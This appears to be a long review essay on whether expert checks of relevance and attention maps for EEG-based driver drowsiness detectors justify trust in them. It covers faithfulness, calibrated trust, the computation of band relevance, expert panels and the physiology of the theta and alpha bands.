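# Do experts' checks of a neural model's attention justify trust in it? The case of drowsiness detection from EEG

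## Background: EEG bands, model attention and calibrated trust

Drowsiness detection from the electroencephalogram (EEG) uses electrical recordings from the scalp to tell whether a person, most often a driver, is alert or close to sleep. Much recent work uses a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples and whose internal numbers are hard to interpret directly. Researchers therefore often map which parts of the signal drove the network's output and compare the map with what specialists say should matter. They commonly present a good match as a reason to trust the network, but a match justifies trust only if several separate conditions all hold.

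### What an EEG records

An EEG electrode picks up small voltage changes that arise when large groups of neurons in the cortex fire partly in sync. EEG needs no surgery and tracks changes within milliseconds, but it is poor at locating where in the brain a signal comes from. Recordings also contain artefacts, which are signals that do not come from the brain. *Interpretable and Robust AI in EEG Systems* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists muscle movements, eye blinks, the heartbeat and nearby electrical devices as sources.

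The Fourier transform separates the EEG signal into rhythms of different frequencies, measured in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). Researchers group these frequencies into bands: delta (about 0.5 to 4 Hz), theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 13), beta (13 to 30) and gamma (above 30). The boundaries are conventions and vary slightly between papers. The strength of the signal within a band is its power, and a band's relative power is its share of the total. Fatigue researchers have long tracked how these shares change, and specialists broadly expect the slower rhythms to grow as a person gets drowsy.

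### From three seconds of signal to a verdict

Cui, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *A Compact and Interpretable Convolutional Neural Network for Cross-Subject Driver Drowsiness Detection*, built a network small enough to follow from end to end. Their data came from a driving simulator in which volunteers had to keep a car in its lane while the software pushed it sideways at random moments. Reaction time was the time until the driver began to steer back. For each push, the researchers took the preceding three seconds of EEG from a single electrode at the back of the head, at 128 readings a second, for a total of 384 readings.

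The researchers labelled each example using reaction time as a proxy for sleepiness. Each driver's baseline was the 5th percentile of their reaction times. An example was "alert" if the reaction time to that push and the average over the preceding 90 seconds were both below 1.5 times the baseline, and "drowsy" if both exceeded 2.5 times. The researchers dropped the rest. After balancing, they had 2,022 examples from 11 people, half alert and half drowsy.

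The network slides 32 filters along the signal. Each filter is a template of 64 numbers that spans half a second. At each of 321 positions, the network multiplies the template by the stretch of signal under it and adds up the products, so a large result means that the stretch resembles the template. The network rescales the results, applies a nonlinear function, and averages each filter's 321 values into one. It then computes two weighted sums of the 32 averages, using separate weights for "alert" and "drowsy", and converts the sums into probabilities. Training adjusts the templates and weights until the probabilities fit the labels.

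The network averaged 73.2% accuracy on people whose recordings were not used in training, at the training length that gave the best result. Guessing would give 50%. A conventional classifier that received only the relative power of four bands reached 69.3%, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

Nothing in this procedure ties the templates to brain rhythms. Training keeps whatever separates the two sets of examples, and that may be a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the model's makers want to detect. *Explainable AI Insights Into EEG Classification and Its Alignment to Neural Correlates* (Eilts, Ivucic and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which brain–computer interfaces based on the P300, a brain response to a stimulus that supposedly occurs wherever the user is looking, turned out to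 depend substantially on eye movements. Muscle tension could be a similar shortcut in drowsiness detection. Awake people tense the muscles of the scalp, which adds fast activity to the EEG, largely in the beta range. A detector that relied on this activity could score well but mistake a drowsy driver who is chewing gum for an alert one.

### Two meanings of "attention"

People often put the question as what the model "pays attention to", which can mean two different things.

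In the strict sense, attention is a calculation inside one kind of network, chiefly the transformer, the design behind large language models and a growing number of EEG models. A transformer cuts the signal into short pieces. For each piece *i* it computes three lists of numbers, a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The attention weight that piece *i* gives to piece *j* is

a(i, j) = exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d) / Σₘ exp(q(i) · k(m) / √d),

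where *d* is the length of the query and key lists and the sum runs over all the pieces. For a given *i* the weights are positive and add up to 1. The network then computes a weighted average of all the values and uses it to update piece *i*. An attention weight thus sets how much of one piece goes into another at one step.

A piece of the input can have an attention weight of 0.9 and no effect on the verdict if later layers multiply its value by zero, and real transformers stack many such steps. Attention rollout, a popular remedy, combines the weights across layers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of six large pre-trained EEG models, points out that rollout still doesn't give a faithful breakdown of the prediction. The study used other methods for its main maps and raw attention weights for a supplementary look at two of the models.

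In the loose sense, a model's attention is whatever its output depends on, however one finds that out. Most drowsiness studies use the word, or the idea, in this sense. The network of Cui and colleagues has no attention weights; they inspected it with a class activation map, which scores each stretch of the input for its contribution to the output. *An EEG Channel Selection Framework for Driver Drowsiness Detection via Interpretability Guidance* (2023) uses the same technique to choose electrodes. *ID3RSNet*, another single-electrode drowsiness network, has attention mechanisms, but its designers explain its outputs with a variant of the class activation map. The survey by Zhou and colleagues sorts EEG interpretation methods into three families: tracing an output backwards through the network, disturbing the input to see what changes, and using models that consist of readable rules. None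 of these families consists of reading off attention weights. Some EEG networks also try to classify the attention of the person wearing the electrodes, which is a separate meaning of the word.

### Relevance maps, faithfulness and expert agreement

A relevance map is any picture or table of how much each part of the input contributed to a model's output, whether it comes from attention weights or from another method. The class activation map is one of the easiest to derive. After its filters, the network of Cui and colleagues only averages and adds, so one can do the sums in a different order. Write h₁(j) for the response of filter 1 at position *j*, and w₁ for that filter's weight in the "drowsy" total. Then

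M(j) = w₁h₁(j) + w₂h₂(j) + … + w₃₂h₃₂(j)

is the contribution of position *j*, and the average of M(j) over all 321 positions equals the "drowsy" total, apart from a constant. A plot of M along the signal shows which moments pushed the verdict towards "drowsy". It does not name a band. Somebody still has to recognise theta or alpha in the highlighted stretch, or else compute band relevance, the share of the model's relevance that falls in one frequency band.

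Faithfulness is the degree to which an attention map reflects what the model computes. Expert agreement, which other writers call alignment or plausibility, is the degree to which the map matches domain knowledge. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) illustrates agreement with a program that finds dogs in photographs. The map agrees with human knowledge if it highlights the dog and disagrees if it highlights the background. In drowsiness detection, the map agrees if it highlights the expected bands, which are the EEG bands that experts say should matter.

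Ideally the experts write that list down before they see the map. *An EEG-based fatigue detection framework integrating interpretable feature selection* shows why. It reports high relevance for electrode C5, over the left centre of the scalp, and then suggests that activity there may relate to preparing responses, which the test tasks required. This explanation may well be right, but a reader cannot tell how many other electrodes could have been explained just as plausibly.

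An invented detector shows how one of the two properties can hold without the other. It computes a "drowsy" score as a weighted sum of the relative power in four bands. Unknown to its makers, it mostly registers muscle tension, because high beta power counts heavily against "drowsy". The experts expect it to rely on theta and alpha. The table shows two maps of one three-second example.

| Band | Relative power | Detector's weight | Contribution to score | Map A | Map B |
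|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| Theta | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 12% | 30% |
| Alpha | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 6% | 30% |
| Beta | 0.2 | −2.0 | −0.40 | 82% | 20% |

Map A assigns relevance according to the size of each contribution. It is faithful, but the expert objects because it puts only 18% in the expected bands, theta and alpha. Map B repeats how strong each rhythm was in the recording, so it contains no information about the detector. The expert may still find it reassuring because it puts 60% in theta and alpha. If the makers replaced the detector with a sound one that weighed only theta and alpha, map A would put 100% in those bands and map B would not change.

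Real maps are rarely as empty as map B, but whether each one is faithful is an open question. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, warned that researchers widely used such maps without knowing how accurately they reflect a model's decisions. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) applied several methods to one type of network that detects depression from EEG. The methods' rankings of electrodes overlapped in part but differed substantially, though the broad pattern fitted earlier findings on depression. So results can agree with the literature even when the methods disagree about what the network uses.

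### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Studies of explained models measure trust through ratings or willingness to recommend the model. Reliance is behaviour, such as following or overruling the model's output. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, since an operator can trust a machine and still leave it off because it takes too long to start.

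People can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. The goal is calibrated trust, which is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. A system's average reliability can be a poor guide to how much to trust it in a particular case. The drowsiness network of Cui and colleagues had an average accuracy of 73%, but its accuracy ranged from 53% on one driver to 88% on another, so trust that fits the average is far too high for the first driver.

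A rise in trust is therefore a different finding from an improvement in calibration. Suppose specialists judge two detectors, one that gets 80 verdicts in 100 right and one that gets 50, which is no better than chance. They first estimate that each will get 65 right. Then they see relevance maps. If they now estimate 80 for both, average trust has risen by 15 points, but the average error of their estimates is still 15, and they overrate the worse detector by 30. If they instead estimate 80 for the better detector and 50 for the worse one, average trust is unchanged and calibration is perfect. If a study reports only the average rating, the harmful first outcome will look like a success and the ideal second one like no effect. A study that shows people only good models can't distinguish the two outcomes either, because the better detector's rating rises from 65 to 80 in both.

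Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call a model trustworthy if it can keep a stated "contract", such as telling drowsiness from alertness in drivers who were not in its training data. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. A polished screen design may go along with a good model, because well-funded projects tend to have both, but trust based on the design would remain even if the predictions became much worse. Such trust is unwarranted even when the model is good. Researchers can test for warranted trust by measuring trust, changing the model's real quality, and measuring trust again. Only the part of trust that changes with the model's quality is warranted. Distrust can be warranted in the same way, and an explanation can rightly produce it when the model is bad.

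They also state that for trust to rest on a model's reasoning, the user must understand the reasoning the model really follows, and that reasoning must match the user's prior idea of good reasoning. This requires both a faithful map and expert agreement, and Map B provides only the appearance of expert agreement.

### The chain of claims

Zhou and colleagues describe an interpretable EEG model as one whose inner workings conform to physiological principles, and write that interpretability can foster users' trust. By that definition, a perfectly accurate picture of the muscle-tension detector would count as a failure of interpretability, even though its makers need that picture. The definition combines several claims that can fail independently. A map that matches experts' expectations justifies their trust only if all of the following hold.

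1. **The map shows what the model uses.** This is faithfulness, and looking at the map harder cannot establish it. Map B would convince anyone who did not also examine the detector.

2. **The experts' expectation is right.** A mismatch may expose a gap in the expectation instead of a fault in the model. Zhou and colleagues mention sleep models that drew on electrodes at the edge of the scalp, where regular eye movements leave a trace. The signal was closely related to the sleeper's state, and researchers had long overlooked it.

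3. **A bad model would fail the check.** A test that everything passes carries no information. A network could put its relevance in theta and alpha and still perform badly on new drivers, or pick up slow eye movements that share those frequencies with the brain. Širca and colleagues, whose own maps broadly matched known physiology, call such a match necessary but not sufficient evidence of trustworthy decoding. Even "necessary" is too strong if the expectation in claim 2 is incomplete.

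4. **Experts adjust their trust accordingly.** They have to lower it after a real failure as readily as they raise it after a pass, and by an amount that fits how much the check can tell them. This is a claim about people, and no analysis of EEG signals can settle it.

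## How experts check which bands a model uses

In a full check of a drowsiness detector, researchers write down the expected bands, choose recordings, compute band relevance, show the result to experts, score the match and decide what to do about it. Small choices, such as how to treat negative contributions, can make a detector pass when it would otherwise fail.

### Writing down the expectation

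The experts name the bands they expect the model to use before anyone computes a map. For drowsiness, these might be theta and alpha. The experts also need to set numerical thresholds, because almost any map puts some relevance in those two bands. For example, a detector could pass if at least 70% of its band relevance falls in theta and alpha and no other band holds more than 15%. These figures are invented, and a team could defend others, as long as it fixes them early and some real detector could miss them. The team should also fix the band limits, because definitions differ on whether an 8 Hz rhythm is theta or alpha.

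Without such a rule, it is hard for a model to fail the check. In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) inspected several large pre-trained EEG models, including one they had tuned to tell people with major depression from healthy people. Much of the band relevance fitted the literature. For healthy people, for instance, alpha relevance was concentrated towards the back of the head, where resting alpha is strongest. But the maps did not show the left–right difference in frontal alpha that researchers have linked to depression, and they showed high, diffuse gamma relevance, which Ma and Wang think probably includes muscle activity. They suggested that the model takes in the left–right difference implicitly, and concluded that the maps validated the physiological interpretability of its decisions. They may be right about the model, but it passed their check even though its maps lacked an expected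 marker and probably included an artefact.

### Choosing the recordings

The recordings should come from people whose data was not used in training, and they should cover all four outcomes: drowsy drivers correctly detected, alert drivers correctly classified, false alarms and misses. If a network relies on theta for most drivers and on muscle activity for a few, an average over its correct classifications will show mainly theta. Its reliance on muscle activity will be easier to see in the misses, such as a drowsy driver who was classified as alert while chewing gum.

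Researchers often examine only the cases where a model does well. Ma and Wang averaged only over examples that the model had classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.7. Rajpura and Meena (2024), in *Towards Optimising EEG Decoding using Post-hoc Explanations and Domain Knowledge*, trained a separate network for each person to tell left-fist from right-fist movements, real or imagined, and kept only the 16 of 109 people for whom the network beat chance by at least 10%. This selection is sensible in that a network that has learned nothing has nothing to explain. But somebody deciding whether to trust a model also needs to know what it uses when it fails, which the resulting maps don't show.

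### Band relevance from attention weights

Attention weights give band relevance only if each piece of the transformer's input belongs to a single band. A designer can arrange this by filtering the signal into four bands and cutting each filtered signal into short pieces. The share of attention that goes to band *b* is then

A(b) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ a(i, j), with *j* running over the pieces in band *b*,

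where *n* is the total number of pieces and a(i, j) is the weight that piece *i* gives to piece *j*. Each piece's weights add up to 1, so the shares of all the bands do too. A network with several layers has several such tables, which researchers have to average or combine.

The calculation takes almost no extra computation because the network has already produced the attention weights. It can't be done for the large EEG models that Ma and Wang describe, because they cut the signal along the time axis and every piece contains every band. In other models, a band's total depends on how many pieces it has. If beta has eight pieces and delta, theta and alpha have four each, a network that spreads its attention evenly will give beta 40%. Attention weights are also never negative, so the total doesn't show whether a band pushes the verdict towards "drowsy" or away from it. Since a large weight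 need not affect the verdict at all, this method gives the weakest evidence of those described here.

### Band relevance through a Fourier layer

Many other methods assign relevance to single readings. For a three-second recording with 384 readings, they return 384 scores, and no single reading belongs to theta or alpha. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, address this by converting the recording into its frequencies with the Fourier transform. They then add a layer to the front of the trained network that converts the frequencies back into the original readings. The original network receives the same readings as before, so its output doesn't change and it needs no retraining. The extended network takes frequencies as its input, so any method that scores inputs will score frequencies.

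Their main scoring method is layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the network's output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then the layer below that, down to the input. If unit *i* contributed z(i, j) to unit *j*, its relevance is

R(i) = Σⱼ [z(i, j) / Σₘ z(m, j)] · R(j).

At the bottom, each reading x(n) has a relevance R(n). Now write the recording as a sum of waves, x(n) = Σₖ sₖ(n), where sₖ(n) = Aₖ cos(2πkn/N + φₖ) is the height of wave *k* at reading *n*, *N* is the number of readings, and Aₖ and φₖ are the wave's size and starting point. Applying the same rule once more gives the relevance of the wave:

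R(wave k) = Σₙ [sₖ(n) / x(n)] · R(n).

A wave that supplies a third of the voltage at some reading receives a third of that reading's relevance. The fractions at each reading add up to 1, so the conversion doesn't change the total relevance. A band's relevance is the sum of the relevance of its waves. In a three-second recording, wave *k* has a frequency of k/3 Hz, so theta covers waves 12 to 23 and alpha covers waves 24 to 38. The fraction becomes very large when the voltage x(n) is close to zero, so Vielhaben and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator.

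They tried the method on artificial signals in which a network had to detect which of four frequencies were present. With little noise, 94% of the positive relevance was on the correct frequencies, and with heavy noise 80% was. When they cut the signal into windows a tenth as long, to see how the frequencies changed over time, the low-noise figure fell to 36%. EEG analysis has the same trade-off between time and frequency resolution. A half-second window can only separate frequencies at least about 2 Hz apart, and the theta band is only 4 Hz wide.

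In their most relevant example, a network sorted heartbeats into five types with 95.3% accuracy. For a typical normal beat, a map over time put the relevance on the sharp central spike, which cardiologists also examine. The frequency map put much of it at zero hertz, which is the average level of the signal. Zero hertz was the most relevant component in 44.3% of the test examples. A cardiologist who saw only the map over time might well have approved the network. In EEG, a network could similarly rely on slow electrode drift, which can lie below the delta band. A table of band relevance therefore needs a row for everything outside the named bands.

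### Band relevance by removing a band

It is also possible to take a band out of the recording, run the network again and see how far the output moves:

D(b) = f(x) − f(x without band b),

where f is the probability of "drowsy". The band's share is the size of D(b) divided by the sum of the sizes for all bands.

*timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) describes how to remove a frequency band from signals in general with a band-stop filter, which suppresses one range of frequencies and leaves the rest. The paper compares an elliptic filter, which cuts sharply but can become unstable, with a least-squares filter, which cuts less sharply but is more dependable. It recommends the least-squares filter for most uses, although removing theta with this filter also removes a little alpha.

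A network that was not trained on recordings without theta may also react to the unusual input rather than to the loss of theta. One safeguard is to replace the theta in the recording with theta from another person's recording. The result then depends on the donor, since swapping one drowsy person's theta for another's may change very little. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore draw several donors from each class and average the results. Their swap does not change the signal's average level, and they test that separately, which is the test needed for the heartbeat network.

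Removing bands one at a time misses redundancy. If a network returns 0.90 whenever either theta or alpha is strong, and both are strong, removing either one alone changes nothing, though the network depends entirely on the pair. Mujkanovic and colleagues switch bands off in many random combinations and fit a simple model with one coefficient per band, a technique called SHAP. With four bands there are 16 combinations, so a researcher can run them all.

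Ma and Wang apply the idea to one electrode at a time. Let x be the recording at electrode *c*, let x′ be the same recording with band *b* filtered out, and let F be the model's output for the class in question. Their band attribution is

BA(c, b) = Σₜ [x(t) − x′(t)] · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x(t) dα, with the slope taken at x′ + α(x − x′).

The calculation starts from the filtered recording, restores the missing band in tiny steps, and adds up how much the output changes. These changes add up to the whole change, so BA(c, b) equals F(x) − F(x′), the same drop one would get by running the model twice. The advantage of the integral is that it also divides the drop among moments in the recording. Averaging over many examples gives a table of electrodes against bands, in which alpha from the back of the head and muscle activity near the temples would appear in different places. Redundancy is a problem here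 too, because neighbouring electrodes pick up much the same rhythm. Filtering alpha out of one electrode may hardly change the output of a model that can still read it from the next.

### A worked example

An invented network gives a three-second recording a drowsy probability of 0.90. A researcher removes each band in turn.

| Band removed | Drowsy probability | Drop | Share of all drops |
|---|---|---|---|
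| None | 0.90 | – | – |
| Delta | 0.85 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Theta | 0.40 | 0.50 | 54% |
| Alpha | 0.55 | 0.35 | 38% |
| Beta | 0.88 | 0.02 | 2% |

The drops add up to 0.92, and theta and alpha account for 0.85 of that, or about 92%. If the drops were spread evenly over the four bands, theta and alpha would account for 50%. The network passes on this recording under the invented rule, which requires at least 70% in the expected bands and at most 15% in any other band.

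Fifty percent is one of several reasonable comparisons. It assumes that relevance is split equally among the bands, though beta is 17 Hz wide and theta only 4. If relevance were spread evenly over every hertz from 0.5 to 30, about 31% would fall in theta and alpha. A map that only copied the strength of each rhythm, like map B in the background section, could put 60% there. The network's 92% exceeds all three figures, but a result of 55% would fall short of the 60%, so the team should choose its comparison along with its pass mark.

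The result also depends on the scale used to measure drops in the network's output. Probabilities are compressed near 0 and 1, so a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 looks trivial even though the odds drop from 999:1 to 99:1. Researchers can avoid this by measuring drops in the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In the example, this lowers the share of theta and alpha from 92% to 87%, a small change that could be much larger for a very confident network.

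Discarding negative contributions is more dangerous. In the muscle-tension detector from the background section, beta counts so heavily against "drowsy" that theta and alpha hold only 18% of the relevance, and the detector fails the check. If the researcher keeps only the positive contributions, theta and alpha hold 100%, and the detector gets a perfect score even though it detects clenched jaws. This mistake is realistic because Grad-CAM, a popular variant of the class activation map, sets negative values to zero by design. A researcher who uses it should also compute the map for "alert", where beta would reappear.

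### Asking the experts and combining their answers

The experts should see the band shares next to the recording itself, without being told the model's accuracy or which model its makers prefer. An expert who knows that a detector is 95% accurate has a reason to find its map convincing, so their approval partly reflects the accuracy figure instead of adding new information. The experts should also be shown some maps from a network trained on scrambled labels, without being told which maps those are. If they approve those too, their approval means little.

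Actual checks can be much less rigorous than this. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that in many evaluations, researchers asked people a yes-or-no question about whether something was explainable, or compared their own method with an obviously worse one that contained logical flaws or bad grammar. Some evaluations used only two or three domain experts. Many papers did not disclose the participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers.

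*This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025) gave experts a more concrete task. It presents a network that detects the brief discharges between epileptic seizures and explains each verdict by showing similar EEGs. Five physicians, four of them board-certified with 2 to 16 years of practice, ranked candidate recordings by how closely they resembled each of 100 inputs. The physicians didn't need to decide whether they liked the explanation, and their ranking could contradict the network's.

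Band shares can be scored numerically, and the score should reflect both expected bands that the model neglects and unexpected bands that it uses. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) quotes one team that checked only whether an explanation contained all the evidence that clinicians had called significant. This was reasonable because the team wanted to know whether a deliberately short explanation had left out anything important. Detecting shortcuts, however, requires checking for extra factors. The muscle-tension detector uses some theta and some alpha, so it would pass a test for omissions.

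With several experts, a team can combine their expectations or their verdicts. To combine expectations, each expert privately distributes 100 points over the bands before seeing any map, and the team takes the median for each band, rescaled to add up to 100. To combine verdicts, each expert rates every map alone, and the team averages the ratings of each map. The average needs a measure of agreement beside it, because experts who approve nearly everything will agree by accident. If two experts each approve 90% of maps, they would agree on 82% of them even if they judged independently and at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

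κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two experts agree on 86% of the maps, kappa is 0.04/0.18, or about 0.22, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Most of that agreement would be expected by chance, so it isn't a consensus. Similar measures exist for larger panels. The individual scores are also worth keeping, because an average can hide an important disagreement. Ratings of 5, 5, 4, 4 and 1 average 3.8, but the 1 may come from the only expert who recognised muscle activity. The experts should discuss such cases, but only after they have all submitted their scores.

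### Responding to a mismatch

When a map fails the check, the model may be at fault, and the simplest repair is to remove the input it should not be using. In their fist-movement study, Rajpura and Meena first trained networks on all 64 electrodes and got an average accuracy of 72.60%. They then retrained them on only 21 electrodes near the brain areas that control movement. Average accuracy fell by 1.75 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the relevance moved to places that made sense for hand movements. Individual results varied more, as one person's accuracy fell by almost 12 points and another's rose by more than 7. The researchers had also picked their 16 people because the 64-electrode networks did well on them. This inflates the 64-electrode figure, so the true loss in accuracy from dropping the other electrodes may be even smaller.

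They also retrained the network on the 17 electrodes that Grad-CAM had marked as most relevant, and performance fell significantly, by 5.97 points. Textbook knowledge about the brain was a better guide to useful electrodes than the network's own relevance map.

If a network receives only movement-related electrodes, its relevance map cannot highlight any others, so the improved map is not evidence that the network has learned anything better. Filtering out beta before training a drowsiness detector creates the same problem. The filter removes some of the muscle activity the detector could have used, perhaps along with some real information about alertness, but it also guarantees that beta's share of the relevance will be zero, whatever the network has learned from the other bands.

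Rajpura and Meena relied on published knowledge and suggest user studies with experts as a further step. Expert feedback can enter the training more directly, as a penalty:

training loss = prediction error + λ × relevance outside the expected bands,

where λ sets how much the experts' objection counts against accuracy. The network then has to find a solution that predicts well and produces an acceptable map. But it may find one that changes the map more than the reasoning, especially if the map was a loose description of the reasoning to begin with. After such training the original check has lost its independence, much as an exam does once the pupils have seen the questions. The makers need another way of computing band relevance, and new drivers, to find out whether anything improved.

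Experts' expectations about which bands a model should use are sometimes wrong. Zhou and colleagues describe a study of seizure detection in which specialists regarded high gamma frequencies as a key feature. The relevance maps showed that the network also classified some low-amplitude patterns as seizure activity, and Zhou and colleagues treat this as a useful addition to what specialists knew. They may be right, but the finding could also be a quirk of that dataset, and a team that revises its expectation after every surprise will never reject a model. A revised expectation should count as a hypothesis until it has predicted the band relevance of a new model on new recordings.

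The label may also be wrong. In Cui and colleagues' driving data, "drowsy" means slow to steer back into the lane, but a driver who is wide awake and thinking about something else can be slow too. If the network classifies such a driver as alert and its map looks sensible, the result counts as an error even though the network may have classified the driver's brain state correctly. Video of the driver's eyes or an independent reading of the EEG could help decide. How likely the label is to be wrong depends on where it comes from. In the heartbeat data that Vielhaben and colleagues used, at least two cardiologists had annotated each beat, so a mismatch there gives much less reason to doubt the label than a mismatch with a label based on reaction time alone.

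### Steps that EEG studies usually skip

Most EEG studies have skipped this procedure. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, searched the literature in November 2021 and found 33 studies that explained their models, against 5,951 papers on deep learning and EEG, or less than 0.6%. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because their search for the 33 depended on words such as "interpretable". The field has also grown since then. They observed that most of the studies showed only the map of a single example or the average for one person, which is too little to reveal a model that behaves differently on different drivers. They also report that over 60% of deep-learning studies on EEG did nothing to remove artefacts, so the models that most needed a check for muscle activity and eye movements were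 common.

Asking experts is rarer still, at least outside EEG, where *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* found the rate given in its title. Expert checks also seem rare in EEG research on autism. In *The Emerging Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in EEG-Based Autism Research*, Martelli, Colella and colleagues (2026) screened 301 records and found 11 studies that met their criteria. Their summary of how each study evaluated its explanations lists no expert raters. One team correlated its network's features with clinical scores of autism symptoms, and another compared the relevant features with ordinary statistics on the beta band. These checks are reasonable, and in some ways more robust than an expert panel, but they don't show whether specialists would accept the model's reasoning.

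The researchers usually compare the map with domain knowledge themselves, after they have seen it and know the model's accuracy. Ma and Wang give part of this job to a large language model, which judges whether the relevance results are physiologically plausible. This is quick and consistent, but the EEG literature is so large that a reason can be found in it for relevance in almost any band, and a language model can find that reason at least as easily as a person can. None of these surveys reports how many teams wrote down their expected bands in advance.

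Martelli and colleagues hold that a plausible explanation is not enough for clinical use. They ask for at least one test of its robustness and, where feasible, validation on outside data. They also want researchers to link relevance to symptoms and development. Their recommendations do not include a panel of experts.

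## What recordings of drowsy people lead experts to expect

A detector passes the invented rule in the previous section if at least 70% of its relevance falls in theta and alpha. Physiological studies support theta fairly well as a sign of drowsiness. Their support for alpha depends on whether the person's eyes are open, how close the person is to sleep, and how the researchers decided who was drowsy.

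### Average changes in each band

The meta-analysis *The influence of mental fatigue on brain activity* (2020) pooled 21 studies of healthy adults who did mentally tiring tasks. It reports each effect as g, the average change divided by the standard deviation. Theta power rose by 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.60) and alpha power by 0.85 (0.47 to 1.43). The intervals overlap, so it is uncertain whether theta rose more than alpha. Changes in delta and beta were small to moderate. Theta rose strongly at the front, centre and back of the head, while alpha rose moderately at the centre and back.

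An effect of 1.03 is large, but it still leaves a lot of overlap between rested and fatigued recordings. If theta power in the two groups follows bell curves of equal width whose centres lie 1.03 standard deviations apart, the best single cut-off sorts only about 70% of the recordings correctly. Training for accuracy can therefore push a network to use other information as well, whether or not it comes from the brain.

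*The activity of different brain regions in fatigued and drowsy drivers* (Ghojazadeh, Farahbakhsh and colleagues, 2024) covers 65 studies with 1,450 participants. The studies measured EEG changes in too many different ways for a meta-analysis, so the reviewers counted how many found a rise and how many found a fall.

| Band | Effect size in the meta-analysis | Driving studies that found a rise | Driving studies that found a fall |
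|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | small to moderate | 13 | 4 |
| Theta | 1.03 | 36 | 6 |
| Alpha | 0.85 | 48 | 8 |
| Beta | small to moderate | 11 | 20 |
| Gamma | – | 1 | 5 |

The count gives a study of six people the same weight as a study of 72, and it doesn't show how large any change was. Still, theta and alpha clearly rise more often than they fall. Beta tends to fall, but 11 studies found the opposite, so an expert could cite support for either direction.

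The meta-analysis covers mental fatigue, whereas the driving review combines fatigue with drowsiness. Ghojazadeh and colleagues define drowsiness as the urge to fall asleep and fatigue as a disinclination to go on with a task. The studies they included usually tired people with monotonous driving, and only 15 of the 65 kept them from sleeping. *The Application of Electroencephalogram in Driving Safety* notes that EEG researchers usually treat fatigue, drowsiness and sleepiness as the same thing. But a rested driver who is bored after an hour on a simulated motorway may differ from one who has been awake all night, and a network trained on bored drivers may not detect sleep-deprived ones.

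Some of the beta results may also come from how relative power is calculated, as each band's share of the total. Suppose delta, theta, alpha and beta hold 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the power, and theta and alpha then each grow by half. Beta's relative power falls from 20% to about 15%, although the beta rhythm hasn't changed. Studies of absolute and relative power can therefore disagree about beta even when they record the same brain activity.

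Another weakness of band power is that it combines the EEG's rhythms with a broad background that contributes power to every band. *Impact of sleep deprivation on aperiodic activity* separated the two in resting recordings. After a night without sleep, the background shifted, mainly at the back of the head, and this shift was associated with lower self-rated alertness. The power of the alpha rhythm did not change, though the rhythm spread over a wider range of frequencies. A network that responds to higher alpha-band power may therefore be responding to the background, and a table of band relevance would look the same in either case.

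### Why alpha can point either way

Alpha is strongest at the back of the head when a person is awake with closed eyes, and opening the eyes weakens it. An alert driver watching the road therefore starts with little alpha, and drowsiness can increase it. The Karolinska drowsiness test, an EEG measure of sleepiness, relies on this increase. *Rapid changes in arousal states of healthy volunteers during robot-assisted gait training* explains that the proportion of theta and alpha grows as people get sleepier with their eyes open. But someone resting with closed eyes starts with plenty of alpha and loses it as sleep begins.

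Researchers have built definitions of drowsiness on both patterns. *Tests of a New Drowsiness Characterization and Monitoring System* used the Karolinska Drowsiness Scale, which is meant for people doing something. A scorer divides each 20-second window into ten two-second pieces and adds a point for every piece that contains alpha, theta or slow eye movements. *State Changes During Resting-State (Magneto)encephalographic Studies* looked for drowsy stretches in recordings of 66 people with their eyes closed. The signs were brief dropouts of alpha, more theta than elsewhere in the recording, and slow, roving eye movements. Two seconds of alpha would add a point for drowsiness under the first definition but count as normal wakefulness under the second.

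A lack of alpha is just as ambiguous. Brain Products' *VIGALL 2.0* describes a scale from high alertness to sleep onset, and its most alert stage is an EEG without alpha or slow eye movements. Alpha is thus low in someone who is wide awake and busy, higher in someone who is relaxed, and low again in someone who is falling asleep. A network needs another signal, such as theta or slow eye movements, to tell the two low-alpha states apart.

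At rest, sleepier people tend to have less alpha. *Subjective sleepiness correlates negatively with global alpha (8–12 Hz)* (2003) found that sleepiness went with less alpha across the head and more theta towards the front. In *The impact of sleep loss on sustained and transient attention*, people who had slept too little had less alpha with their eyes closed. *Sleep restriction and age effects on waking alpha EEG activity in adolescents* found a weak link in the same direction. Cutting time in bed from ten hours to seven lowered alpha, but a drop of that size went with a rise of only 6 percentage points in the chance of falling asleep during a 20-minute nap test, and a quarter of a point on a self-rated sleepiness scale.

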